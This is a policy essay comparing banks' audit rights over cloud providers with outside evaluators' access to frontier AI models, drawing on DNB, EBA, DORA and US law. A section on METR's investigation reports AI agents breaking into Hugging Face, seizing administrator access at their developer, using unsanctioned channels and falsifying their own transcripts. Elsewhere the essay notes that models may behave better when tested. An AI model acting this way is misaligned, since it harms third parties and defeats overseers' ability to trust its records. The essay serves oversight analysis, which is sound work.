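# What bank supervisors' audit rights over cloud providers teach about outside access to frontier AI models

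## What bank supervisors and AI evaluators need to see, and why they need permission

Banks run much of their business on computers owned by cloud providers, companies that rent computing, storage and software to many customers from shared data centres. Most supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, at first had no say over these providers. Over about fifteen years, supervisors gained rights to inspect the providers, first through the banks' contracts and later by law. Outside testers and regulators now face a similar problem with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They want to examine these models and related records, but the companies that build the models mostly decide how much outsiders can see.

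Suppose a bank runs its payments system in its own data centre. The supervisor can send examiners there to ask the engineers what happens when the power fails, read the records of past breakdowns and watch a test of the backup. Then the bank moves the system to a cloud provider. Customers notice no difference and the bank keeps its licence, but the machines are now in someone else's building and someone else's staff repair them. The supervisor's powers apply to banks, so examiners can't use them to inspect that building or question those staff. At the bank, they will find a contract, some monthly reports and an on-screen control panel.

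Ohpen, a Dutch firm, sells core banking software, the programs that keep a bank's accounts and record its transactions. According to Finextra's *Dutch central bank approves Amazon Web Services cloud for banking applications*, Ohpen chose Amazon's cloud to host its software, and its chief executive, Chris Zadeh, said that large Dutch banks were already moving their entire retail platforms there. Zadeh was selling the product, so he may have overstated this. A bank in this position has a contract with Ohpen, and Ohpen has one with Amazon, so two contracts separate the Dutch central bank from the machines that run the bank's software.

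### Outsourcing, and who answers for it

A bank is outsourcing when it has another company do work it would otherwise do itself. Banks did this long before the cloud, for jobs such as sorting cheques and preparing statements. Out-Law News reported that De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, treats cloud computing as a form of outsourcing, so a Dutch bank that moves to the cloud has to meet the existing outsourcing requirements. It must analyse the risks, agree with the provider on who can access the data and where it is stored, and make sure that none of it remains with the provider when the contract ends.

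The one thing the cloud changes is that customers share equipment. A provider's software divides a single physical machine among many customers and moves work between machines, sometimes between buildings, as demand changes, so there may be no particular computer that an examiner could identify as the bank's. An examiner who inspects the shared equipment may also come close to other customers' data, and because those customers never agreed to an inspection by a banking authority, the provider has a legitimate reason to refuse.

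Sharing also means that many banks depend on the same few companies. When the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) finalised its guide to cloud outsourcing, Anneli Tuominen of its supervisory board said that banks were relying on "a handful of third-party service providers". A fault at one provider can affect many banks at once.

A bank supervisor's work is largely preventive. The supervisor licenses banks, sets standards for their finances and management, sends examiners to check, and can order a bank to fix problems before it fails. Supervisors oversee technology as well as loans and capital, especially technology that supports a critical or important function, such as payments. A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the firm's business, finances or legal compliance. For cloud computing, DNB's oversight extends beyond these functions. Firms must tell DNB about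 any cloud plans, however minor the activity, and it keeps a register of the contracts.

In the jurisdictions relevant here, a bank stays responsible for what it outsources. In the United States, work that a bank does through a service provider has to meet the same requirements as work the bank does itself. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology risks of financial firms, follows the same principle. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that financial firms still have to manage the risks of using a technology supplier even when European authorities oversee it directly.

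The rule stops a bank from shedding its legal duties by signing a contract, so the supervisor always has somebody to hold to account. But the bank may know little more about the provider's machines than the supervisor does, and a small bank is a minor customer of a very large company. Although the supervisor can fine the bank after a failure, it still won't know beforehand whether the backup works.

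Dutch financial firms may use a cloud provider only if DNB has the right to examine it, as Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB reaches agreement with Google on right to examine* (2016) explains. The rule binds the firms, which DNB already has authority over, but it also gives DNB leverage over providers, because a provider that wants banks as customers has to grant that right.

### Frontier models, and what an outsider can see of them

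A developer is the company that trains a frontier model and controls access to it. To train the model, the developer starts with a network of billions of numbers, runs enormous amounts of material through it, and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the network's output. Three things from this process and from the model's later use matter to anyone who wants to check the model.

- **Weights** are the numbers themselves, once training has fixed them. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, and can also train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.
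- **Logs** are records of what people asked a model, what it produced and did, and what staff and monitoring systems did in response. If a model deleted a customer's files last month, the logs are where an investigator would look.
- **Training data** are the text, images, tasks and feedback from which the model learned. They can show which behaviour the developer rewarded, or whether the questions in a safety test had already turned up in training.

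Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The strongest models are mostly closed, meaning customers send requests through an app or a programming interface while the developer keeps control of the weights. Outside access is a bigger problem for closed models, but it can also be a problem for open ones because a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the logs and training data.

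An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the field in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. The private evaluators they name include Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, and METR, which measures how far a model can do substantial tasks by itself. Governments also have evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Evaluators' work includes testing whether a model could help somebody build a chemical weapon and attacking its safeguards to see if they hold.

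How much an evaluator can learn from such a test depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator types in requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the evaluator can also see the model's internal workings, including its weights and the activity inside the network as it computes. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as permission to retrain the model on new examples without holding a copy of it.

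When a model refuses an evaluator's request for help with a cyberattack, an evaluator with only outside access learns just that the model refuses that wording. The model may comply with another wording, and nobody can try them all. Hurel and colleagues point out that black-box tests cover a limited number of inputs, and that evaluators' own assumptions influence which inputs they choose. An evaluator with deeper access can retrain the model to stop refusing, then test whether it is capable of helping with the attack.

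Hurel and colleagues define white-box access broadly, to include training data and the developer's internal documents as well as the weights. But their list of seven types of access does not include logs of how customers used a model, or of what staff did when an alarm went off. Most of the discussion has been about testing a model. Checking how a company behaves with its model requires different material, which a bank examiner would probably ask for first.

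Developers have reasons to limit outside access. A leak of the weights would give away very expensive research, possibly to a foreign state. An outsider with deep access could also tamper with the model, or have a password stolen by someone who would. Google supported the paper, and people from frontier laboratories took part in the workshops behind it, so its long discussion of these worries is unsurprising. The worries are still real, but they leave evaluators with less access. Hurel and colleagues quote a 2025 British government paper which found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need".

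Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but there is no agreement on what "sufficient" means.

### The two triangles side by side

In each case, one party depends on a service, another runs it, and a third has to judge whether it is safe.

| | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
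| Who depends on the service | A bank, and its customers | Users of a model, and people whom its misuse or failure could harm |
| Who controls the thing in question | The cloud provider | The developer |
| Who has to judge the risk | The supervisor | An evaluator or a regulator |
| What they want to see | Data centres, systems, staff, records of failures | Weights, logs, training data |
| What they can see without special permission | The bank's contract and the provider's published documents | The model's answers and the developer's published reports |

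In both cases, the party that must judge the risk has no automatic right to inspect the system. A bank supervisor has strong powers over the bank, but the cloud provider owns the machines. A private AI evaluator has no powers over anyone and works by invitation, while an AI regulator has only the powers a legislature has given it. The outsider therefore starts from material that the owner selected and wrote up. That material may be honest, but the outsider has no way to check, and the owner has a commercial interest in the outcome.

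The chain of contracts is similar too. A bank that uses Ohpen depends on Amazon without dealing with Amazon, and Business Quarter points out that a financial firm may likewise depend on a model developer even though its own contract is with some other software company. The similarity has limits. The clearest is that nobody licenses the ordinary user of a model, so there is no obvious counterpart to the influence supervisors had over cloud providers through the banks.

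### How the banking rights grew

The American statute, the Bank Service Company Act, dates from October 1962, according to the US Code's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies* (2015). Cunningham's *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* (2024) explains that the act lets regulators supervise certain services a bank outsources as if the bank were performing them, though according to Open Banker, regulators gained more direct authority over providers only with a 1978 revision. DNB issued its circular on cloud outsourcing in December 2011 and then had to get each provider's agreement separately, according to Mondaq's *Dutch financial regulator agrees with Microsoft on audit right for cloud contracts*. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. DORA has applied since 17 January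 2025, according to the EBA's *The ESAs provide a roadmap towards the designation of CTPPs under DORA* (2025). In September 2026 the EBA published new guidelines to replace those from 2019, and the new ones leave cloud services to DORA. The 2019 guidelines remain in force until the new ones take effect, for which there is no date yet, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

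### Where the two cases meet

DORA lets the European financial authorities designate a technology company as a critical third-party provider, one so important to the financial sector that they oversee it directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, also covered in PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026), officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, though there is no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, according to Business Quarter.

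Designation would give a public authority the power to inspect a developer and demand information from it, but only for a particular purpose. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the aim of the oversight is the resilience of the services that financial firms receive. An inspector would therefore want to know whether the model keeps running when a data centre floods, and who can break into it. The inspector's remit would not cover whether the model could help somebody make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, unless this threatened the banks. DORA would leave most of evaluators' requests unresolved even if it covered every frontier developer.

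The rules that give bank supervisors access to cloud providers set out what an inspector may see, who grants the right to see it, how far that right extends, who exercises it, when a written report is enough, and who may publish the findings. AI policy has barely formulated these questions for frontier models, and some are now urgent because developers offered in 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies. How useful the banking answers are depends on whether supervisors used their rights to inspect providers, and on what they found.

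## What an audit right contains

The EBA's 2019 outsourcing guidelines are useful for examining the parts of an audit right because they itemize what an inspector may look at. Most of the list is in paragraphs 85 to 97, and a rule about subcontractors is in paragraph 79. The guidelines don't bind cloud providers directly, so a bank has to get its provider to accept each right in the contract.

### The rights in the 2019 guidelines

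Under paragraph 87, a provider that runs a critical or important function for a bank must grant "full access to all relevant business premises", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, including head offices and operations centres. There, the bank may see the devices, systems, networks, information and data used to provide the function, along with related financial information. It may also talk to the provider's staff and to its external auditors, who may know of problems that the provider never mentioned to its customers.

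The provider must also grant "unrestricted rights of inspection and auditing" of the outsourced service, so it can't choose which records the inspector sees. But an inspection must concern the outsourcing and serve to monitor it or to check compliance with the law and the contract. A bank that runs its payments system on a provider's machines can't use the clause to inspect the provider's online shop.

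The supervisor gets the same rights as the bank. So do the resolution authority, which deals with failing banks, and anyone the bank or either authority appoints. The right to appoint someone else matters because few supervisors employ many cloud engineers.

According to Pinsent Masons' *The EBA's new approach to outsourcing and access and audit rights*, the EBA's draft guidelines would have put an unrestricted right of access and audit into every outsourcing contract, but the final version requires it only for critical or important functions. For other functions, paragraph 88 lets the bank decide how much access the risk justifies, bearing in mind that a function can become critical or important later. In every case, the bank's internal auditors must be able to review the function (paragraph 85), and the contract must refer to the authorities' powers to gather information and investigate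 (paragraph 86).

Under paragraph 89, no term in the outsourcing contract or any other agreement may impede or limit the effective exercise of these rights. Providers dislike how broad these requirements are, and Pinsent Masons reports that the EBA turned down requests to write standard clauses. The firm thinks a bank can comply and still give its provider some reassurance about their scope. A rule that visitors must sign in and wear a badge is presumably fine. A limit of one visit a year, or a requirement that the provider approve each visit, would be much harder to reconcile with paragraph 89.

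Under paragraph 79, a bank may agree to the use of a subcontractor, such as Amazon in the Ohpen case, only if the subcontractor grants the bank and its supervisor the same rights of access and audit as the main provider did.

The remaining paragraphs cover how audits are conducted. The bank decides what to audit and how often based on the risk, and follows accepted auditing standards (paragraph 90). The inspector gives reasonable notice of a visit unless there is an emergency or the notice would make the audit ineffective (paragraph 95), as it could when checking whether the night shift locks the server room. Where many customers share equipment, the auditor must avoid or reduce any risk to the others, such as slower service or exposed data (paragraph 96). For complex arrangements like the cloud, the bank must check that its auditors have the necessary skills (paragraph 97). Several banks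 may also share one audit or, within limits, rely on certificates.

### Access, information, audit and penetration testing

People often use "audit right" to mean three different rights: access, information and audit. Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a payments system would survive a power failure. With an access right, its examiners can enter the data centre and look at the generators. With an information right, they can demand the records of past failures. Neither right lets them check whether the records are accurate. For that they need an audit right in the narrow sense, which lets them pick a sample of failures, compare the provider's records with the bank's, and request a test of the backup and watch it.

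Penetration testing goes further, since the testers try to break in as attackers would. Under paragraph 94, which covers it separately, a bank should be able to carry out such tests, where relevant, to see whether security measures work. The separate treatment makes sense because an attack can damage a live system in a way that reading a log can't. A provider might object to penetration testing even if it accepts every clause about visits and documents.

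An outsider can hold one of these rights without the others. For example, when a developer publishes a long safety report, outsiders receive information but have not audited anything.

### What DORA changed

For cloud contracts, Article 30 of DORA has replaced the EBA guidelines. It lists what a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier must contain. It is binding law, whereas a national supervisor can decline to follow an EBA guideline if it explains why.

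Article 30 keeps much of paragraph 87. Where the service supports a critical or important function, the firm, anyone it appoints and the supervisor must have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. But Article 30 doesn't repeat the 2019 list of devices, networks, staff and external auditors. A bank that wants to question its provider's auditors would be wise to include that right in the contract.

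Some of the changes help inspectors, who may now copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the provider's operations. The ban on obstructive terms now also covers the provider's own policies, so a provider can't cite an internal security rule to keep an inspector out of a room. The provider must cooperate fully with inspections, including those by the Lead Overseer, the European authority that oversees a given critical provider. It must also take part in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Under the 2019 text, banks only had to make sure they could test. Even where the function is minor, the provider must cooperate with the supervisor and the people the supervisor appoints.

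Another change helps providers by letting the parties agree on a different form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Under the 2019 guidelines, the auditor had to take care around other customers, but the inspection went ahead. Nearly everything in a public cloud involves other customers, so a provider could raise this point often. Article 30 also has no rule on reasonable notice and no exception for surprise visits. The contract has to cover the scope, procedure and frequency of inspections, which suits planned visits better than unplanned ones.

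Article 30 contains little on auditing subcontractors. For critical or important functions, a separate EU regulation of 2025 provides the same rights of access, inspection and audit over subcontractors as over the main supplier.

In July 2025 the EBA (2025) opened a consultation on new guidelines for services other than information and communication technology (ICT). These will replace the 2019 guidelines. In *Comments Consultation Paper on EBA Draft Guidelines on the sound management* (GBIC, 2025), the German banking associations objected that the draft carried over parts of the 2019 text that didn't suit such services, and argued that audit rights should apply only where the nature and risk of the service made them relevant. The final guidelines still cover audit rights and subcontracting, according to Morrison Foerster. Once they take effect, banks will have two years to bring existing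 contracts for critical or important functions into line. The firm expects trouble with services that mix ICT and other work, because banks will have to decide which set of rules applies.

For AI, the 2019 text remains the more useful model because it is more specific about what an inspector gets to see.

### The same clauses for a frontier developer

A bank's inspector may see only what the provider uses to deliver the outsourced function. That limit works for a cloud company, whose customers care about the service they buy, but it works badly for an AI developer, which also trains and tests models it never sells and uses some of them internally. A clause that covered only the systems and data used to serve customers would not cover a model that did something dangerous inside the company.

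The clauses below therefore apply to models instead of services. They cover every frontier model the developer has trained, released or not. "Evaluator" includes a regulator's own staff.

| In a bank's contract | Clause for a frontier developer | Counterpart of "systems and data used" |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The evaluator may work where staff train, test and monitor models. | Offices and secure terminals with access to unreleased models |
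| Systems | The evaluator may run every model in scope, with and without its safeguards. | Weights, safety filters, standing instructions, test environments and monitoring tools |
| Data and information | The evaluator may search the records, not just read a selection. | Logs, training data, test results and incident reports |
| Staff | The evaluator may interview staff of its own choosing. | People who trained the model, and people who handled alarms |
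| The provider's external auditors | Earlier evaluators and security auditors may speak freely to the new one. | Their full reports and working notes |
| Unrestricted inspection | The evaluator sets the questions and picks the samples. | Anything in the rows above that bears on the model's safety |
| Supervisor and appointees | A regulator, and anyone it appoints, has the same rights. | The same material, without a second negotiation |
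| No obstructive terms | No contract, usage policy or technical limit may block the work. | Confidentiality agreements, account restrictions and limits on speed |
| Subcontractors | Outside suppliers grant the same rights. | Records at cloud hosts, data-labelling firms and testing contractors |
| Notice, with an exception | The developer gets reasonable notice, unless notice would spoil the test. | Logs and model versions, preserved from the moment of notice |
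| Care for other customers | The evaluator protects users' privacy and keeps the service running. | User conversations, searched on the developer's machines with names removed |
| Skilled auditors | The evaluator shows that it has the people and tools for the task. | Expertise in the model type, and analysis software that it can trust |
| Penetration testing | The evaluator may attack both the model's safeguards and the company's security. | Live safeguards, and the systems that store the weights |

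Some rows, such as talking to engineers, apply to AI evaluators with little change, but others change more than their wording suggests.

A bank examiner with access to systems inspects a server without taking it away. The nearest equivalent for model weights is permission to run the model on the developer's machines, and a clause modelled on paragraph 87 wouldn't give anyone a copy. That should remove part of the developers' worry about leaks, though an evaluator who can run a model with its safeguards off still has a dangerous tool.

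Advance notice of an inspection also raises different concerns for AI models than for data centres. In a data centre, the fear is that staff will tidy up before the visit. An AI developer could replace a model with a newer version or let old logs expire without intending to hide anything, so a duty to preserve both would provide some of the protection of a surprise inspection. The model itself may also recognise a test and behave better during it, a risk that has no equivalent in banking and remains even if nobody at the company knows about the test.

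The banking list doesn't include computing power. An examiner needs a desk, a password and perhaps some software. An evaluator may need to run a model many thousands of times, or use other software to read more text than any team could. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat model access, the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity as separate resources, and find that an auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one with more of another. A contract that promised "full access" but allowed only a hundred queries a day would be close to worthless, so the table lists limits on speed among the obstructive terms.

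### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in enough detail to compare them with the clauses above.

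Three researchers did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July for a visit of two days, which grew into three visits and six days on the premises. They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
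4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

METR had suggested close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

METR had the access to premises and staff that an audit right provides. Its researchers worked at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR found forthcoming. OpenAI also removed technical obstacles when they came up. When its filters against hacking content interfered with METR's analysis, OpenAI provided a version without them. At METR's request, it also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. METR took no payment but estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing.

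METR's access to data was poor at first but good by the end. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, which record individual agents' reasoning and actions, and some of the messages agents had sent each other. METR asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts, along with a much fuller set of messages that arrived only late on the last day. On 3 August, METR proposed a broader collection that would let it check whether anything was missing, but offered to go ahead without one if it could state the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling the full material would take substantial extra time.

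After the second visit, METR reported that its transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search that METR could understand. METR estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message channel. METR learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts.

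This is the case's best evidence for letting the inspector choose the sample. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held back damaging transcripts, and its own check confirmed the gap. It had picked material by searching for signs of the intrusion, a reasonable method that still missed most of the activity. If the work had ended after two days as planned, METR would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity, without knowing about the falsified records.

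METR never got direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask for each dataset and rely on OpenAI's staff to fetch it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. The duty to preserve evidence would have helped here too, because OpenAI collected the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained further control of its systems. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any way that mattered, but it can't rule that out.

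The most important thing the investigators lacked was access to the model itself. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended for production, and the investigators couldn't send it a single query. OpenAI said this was because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Shutting the model down was a sensible precaution, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't restore it for a supervised test. Without such a test, METR could read what the agents had done but couldn't check whether they would do it again.

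A clause copied word for word from a bank contract might not have helped. OpenAI's customers never used this model, so it arguably wasn't among the systems "used" to provide them any service. Only about 5% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI sold.

METR had already described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list included the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. METR got the interviews and nearly all the transcripts. It didn't get access to the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

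That scope is the clearest departure from unrestricted inspection. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Both reasons are coherent, but METR could not examine the agents' use of unsanctioned message channels in training from May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed.

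The parties also agreed to exclude whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. METR does not report any reason from OpenAI for these exclusions. Bank auditors also limit their scope according to risk, but they would be unlikely to exclude the controls that failed and the plan to fix them. METR investigated the agents' behaviour much more than the company's. Nobody asked METR to test whether the defences would now hold, so the review also lacked an equivalent of the penetration-testing clause.

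The researchers' skills aren't in doubt, but their tools are a problem. Nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the intrusion. METR says these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the team without its noticing. The 2019 guidelines don't address auditors who depend on the audited company's product to read the evidence.

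Two of the clauses hardly applied. The transcripts came from tests, so the investigators didn't have to work around customers' private conversations, which would complicate most requests for logs. METR describes no right to demand records from OpenAI's suppliers.

OpenAI's power to redact the report restricted what readers could see more than what METR could investigate. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work even if OpenAI objected. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and did so mainly to protect intellectual property. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The banking guidelines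 give an auditor no right to publish, so METR had more freedom to publish than a bank's auditor would.

METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The last missing clause would give a public authority, such as that board, the same rights. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation as the only external one of the intrusion. They add that the intrusion didn't trigger the reporting duty in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation,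 so the law didn't require OpenAI even to report the incident.

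## Contract, statute or consent as the source of access

METR's researchers got into OpenAI's offices because OpenAI agreed to have them. Better clauses would have helped them, but a clause has no effect unless someone can enforce it. An owner may promise access in a contract, usually because a customer demands it, and the customer can leave if the owner then refuses. A legislature may require access by statute, whether or not the owner agrees, and an owner who defies the statute risks a fine or a ban. If access rests only on consent, the owner can withdraw it later and the visitor has to leave.

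### The Dutch agreements

In December 2011 DNB set out what Dutch financial firms had to do before moving anything to a cloud provider. A firm could meet most of the requirements alone, for instance by analysing the risks. But it also needed the provider to agree that DNB could examine the provider's facilities, and it could not use the provider without that agreement. According to Mondaq, supervisors in the United States and Australia had issued similar circulars, and firms were caught between the rules and their suppliers.

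A single Dutch insurer had little power to make Microsoft rewrite the contract for Office 365, its online email and document service, because Microsoft had so many other customers. DNB therefore approached Microsoft and other providers itself. On 6 November 2012, it announced that Microsoft would accept an audit right in its Office 365 contracts with Dutch financial firms. DNB had also negotiated on behalf of ITSG, an informal group of financial regulators from at least twelve jurisdictions, including the United States, China, Japan, Britain and Germany. It was unusual for a supervisor to bargain directly with a company that financial regulation didn't cover.

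The announcement did not settle how often DNB could visit providers, and in January 2013 DNB wrote on its website that this was a problem. Dutch law lets DNB monitor business operations at any time, but Microsoft and others had proposed contracts that set conditions on how often it could do so. The journalist Loek Essers reported that by July Microsoft had agreed to change its contracts to comply with Dutch law.

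A supervisor limited to one visit a year has to guess when trouble will come, and after the visit the provider knows that nobody will be back for months. DNB got a much better outcome. According to Pinsent Masons' *Amazon cloud platform meets supervision requirements, says Dutch financial services regulator*, a DNB spokesman told Out-Law that the regulator could "visit Microsoft at any moment" to check financial firms' data under specific contracts.

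DNB cleared Amazon Web Services on 11 July 2013. DNB did not publicise the decision, but Amazon announced it. By then DNB also had agreements with IBM, Salesforce and the Dutch telecoms company KPN. The Amazon clearance covered everything from websites to retail banking, including software that other companies, such as Ohpen, ran on Amazon's machines. It meant only that DNB could supervise firms that used Amazon. Those firms still had to meet DNB's other outsourcing requirements.

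Google and DNB agreed on a standard clause for Dutch financial firms on 30 June 2016, four and a half years after the circular, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The delay may have been due as much to low demand for Google's cloud among Dutch banks as to any reluctance by Google.

DNB declined to give Out-Law a copy of its agreement with Microsoft, and its spokesman said there was no template clause that firms could put into their contracts, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud computing, Microsoft, the Dutch regulator and financial services*. Out-Law also asked DNB and Amazon how DNB would audit data on Amazon's platform, but neither replied. Other supervisors and other providers' customers therefore couldn't copy the wording that DNB and Microsoft had already agreed on.

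Years later, some contracts still did not properly provide for a right to audit or examine. Stibbe's *DNB publishes guidelines for outsourcing notifications by insurers* reports that on 30 November 2020 DNB announced that contracts between various regulated firms and a large IT supplier were structurally non-compliant, partly for this reason. DNB can catch such gaps with little effort, because it asks firms to paste the clause on the supervisor's right to examine into the form for reporting an outsourcing contract, according to its *Notes to the outsourcing notification form*.

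### Why the providers agreed

DNB had no authority over Microsoft, Amazon or Google, but it did have authority over their customers. The argument for using that leverage goes roughly like this:

1. A supervisor can forbid banks to use a provider that refuses inspection.
2. Providers want banks' business more than they dislike inspection.
3. Supervisors in other countries want the same right, so a provider can't avoid the issue by selling to foreign banks instead.
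4. A provider therefore does better by agreeing.

The first premise is legally sound, though DNB may have applied the ban flexibly. When Amazon announced its clearance, Steve Midgley, who ran its cloud business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said large Dutch banks were already running their retail platforms on Amazon thanks to its work with DNB. So some banks had apparently moved before any approval became public, presumably with DNB's knowledge.

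The second premise has good support. Dan Read, a partner at the law firm TLT, says in Computer Weekly's *EBA outsourcing guidelines* that the big providers accepted supervisors' terms because they had to "in order to participate in the financial services market". Read was not speaking for the providers, but each of them wrote special terms for financial firms, which fits his explanation. Google Cloud's *DNB Good Practices for managing outsourcing risks* goes through DNB's rules one at a time and shows where Google's contract meets them.

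Competition between providers probably helped as well. After the Dutch agreement, Dervish Tayyip, a legal director at Microsoft, said that banks could use the cloud and still comply with regulations if they chose their provider carefully. Microsoft was using the audit right it had granted as a sales argument. Once one provider advertises such a right, the others have to explain to banks why they won't offer it.

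The third premise has less support. Mondaq reports that DNB approached Microsoft on the group's behalf and that foreign supervisors benefited, but that doesn't show that Microsoft gave way because of the group. Microsoft also stood to gain from a joint approach, since it would otherwise have had to negotiate with each supervisor separately. John Salmon of Pinsent Masons argued that deals between every regulator and every provider were not an effective way forward.

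Providers had a serious objection to on-site visits. "You can't have customers turning up at your datacentre all the time," Read said. A large provider has thousands of customers in finance, and if each of them, its auditors and its supervisor can visit, the visitors become a security problem for everybody else. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had accepted part of this in its 2016 guidance, which gave firms access to a provider's business premises but said these did not necessarily include data centres, and that providers could restrict some sites for legitimate security reasons. The later European rules kept the right to visit but sought to address the number of visits by letting banks share an audit or, within limits, rely on certificates.

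Salmon went further, doubting that on-site audits told regulators much about the quality of data processing or that regulators had the resources to inspect machines abroad. He suggested that "effective access" to premises, the phrase in the European investment rules of the time, could mean digital access. He was right that walking through a data centre won't reveal who can read a bank's files. But an examiner who works only through the provider's screens sees what the provider has set them up to show, and can't approach engineers in person to ask about past events. Salmon's suggestion is partly right for frontier models. An evaluator needs a terminal that can run the model and has no use for the building where the weights are stored, but METR's interviews with nine OpenAI researchers would have been hard to replace with digital access.

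### The American statute

The Bank Service Company Act treats certain outsourced services as the bank's own work, so US regulators can examine them without the provider's agreement. Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the bank only has to tell its regulator about the arrangement within thirty days.

Until 1978, Congress let a bank outsource a service only if both the bank and the company doing the work gave the regulator satisfactory assurances that it could examine the work. DNB set a similar condition in 2011, when it asked that customers not buy until the supplier agreed to inspection. In 1978 Congress dropped the assurances and required the bank only to notify its regulator. The European Union later took a similar path, from contract clauses to direct oversight under DORA. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that regulators can use leverage over customers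 as a stopgap until legislators act.

The act predates the cloud by decades, and its reach was still open to interpretation in 2019. That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Reserve was considering whether to examine companies that store banks' data. A deputy general counsel at the Fed said the Fed believed it had the authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. That summer, Jelena McWilliams, then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, had said her agency had "limited ability" to examine outside providers.

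In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to look at its backup systems and its ability to withstand failures. The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia* reports that an Amazon employee chaperoned them and let them read certain documents on Amazon laptops. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019) says they couldn't take anything away. Banking Dive reported that when the Fed later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the Fed would store and use the information, who would see it and for how long.

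All three accounts repeat one *Wall Street Journal* story, so they don't confirm one another. There is little doubt that the visit took place. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, a later article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes it as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. But the details about the chaperone, the laptops and the argument over documents rest on the *Journal*'s sources, who were people familiar with the visit.

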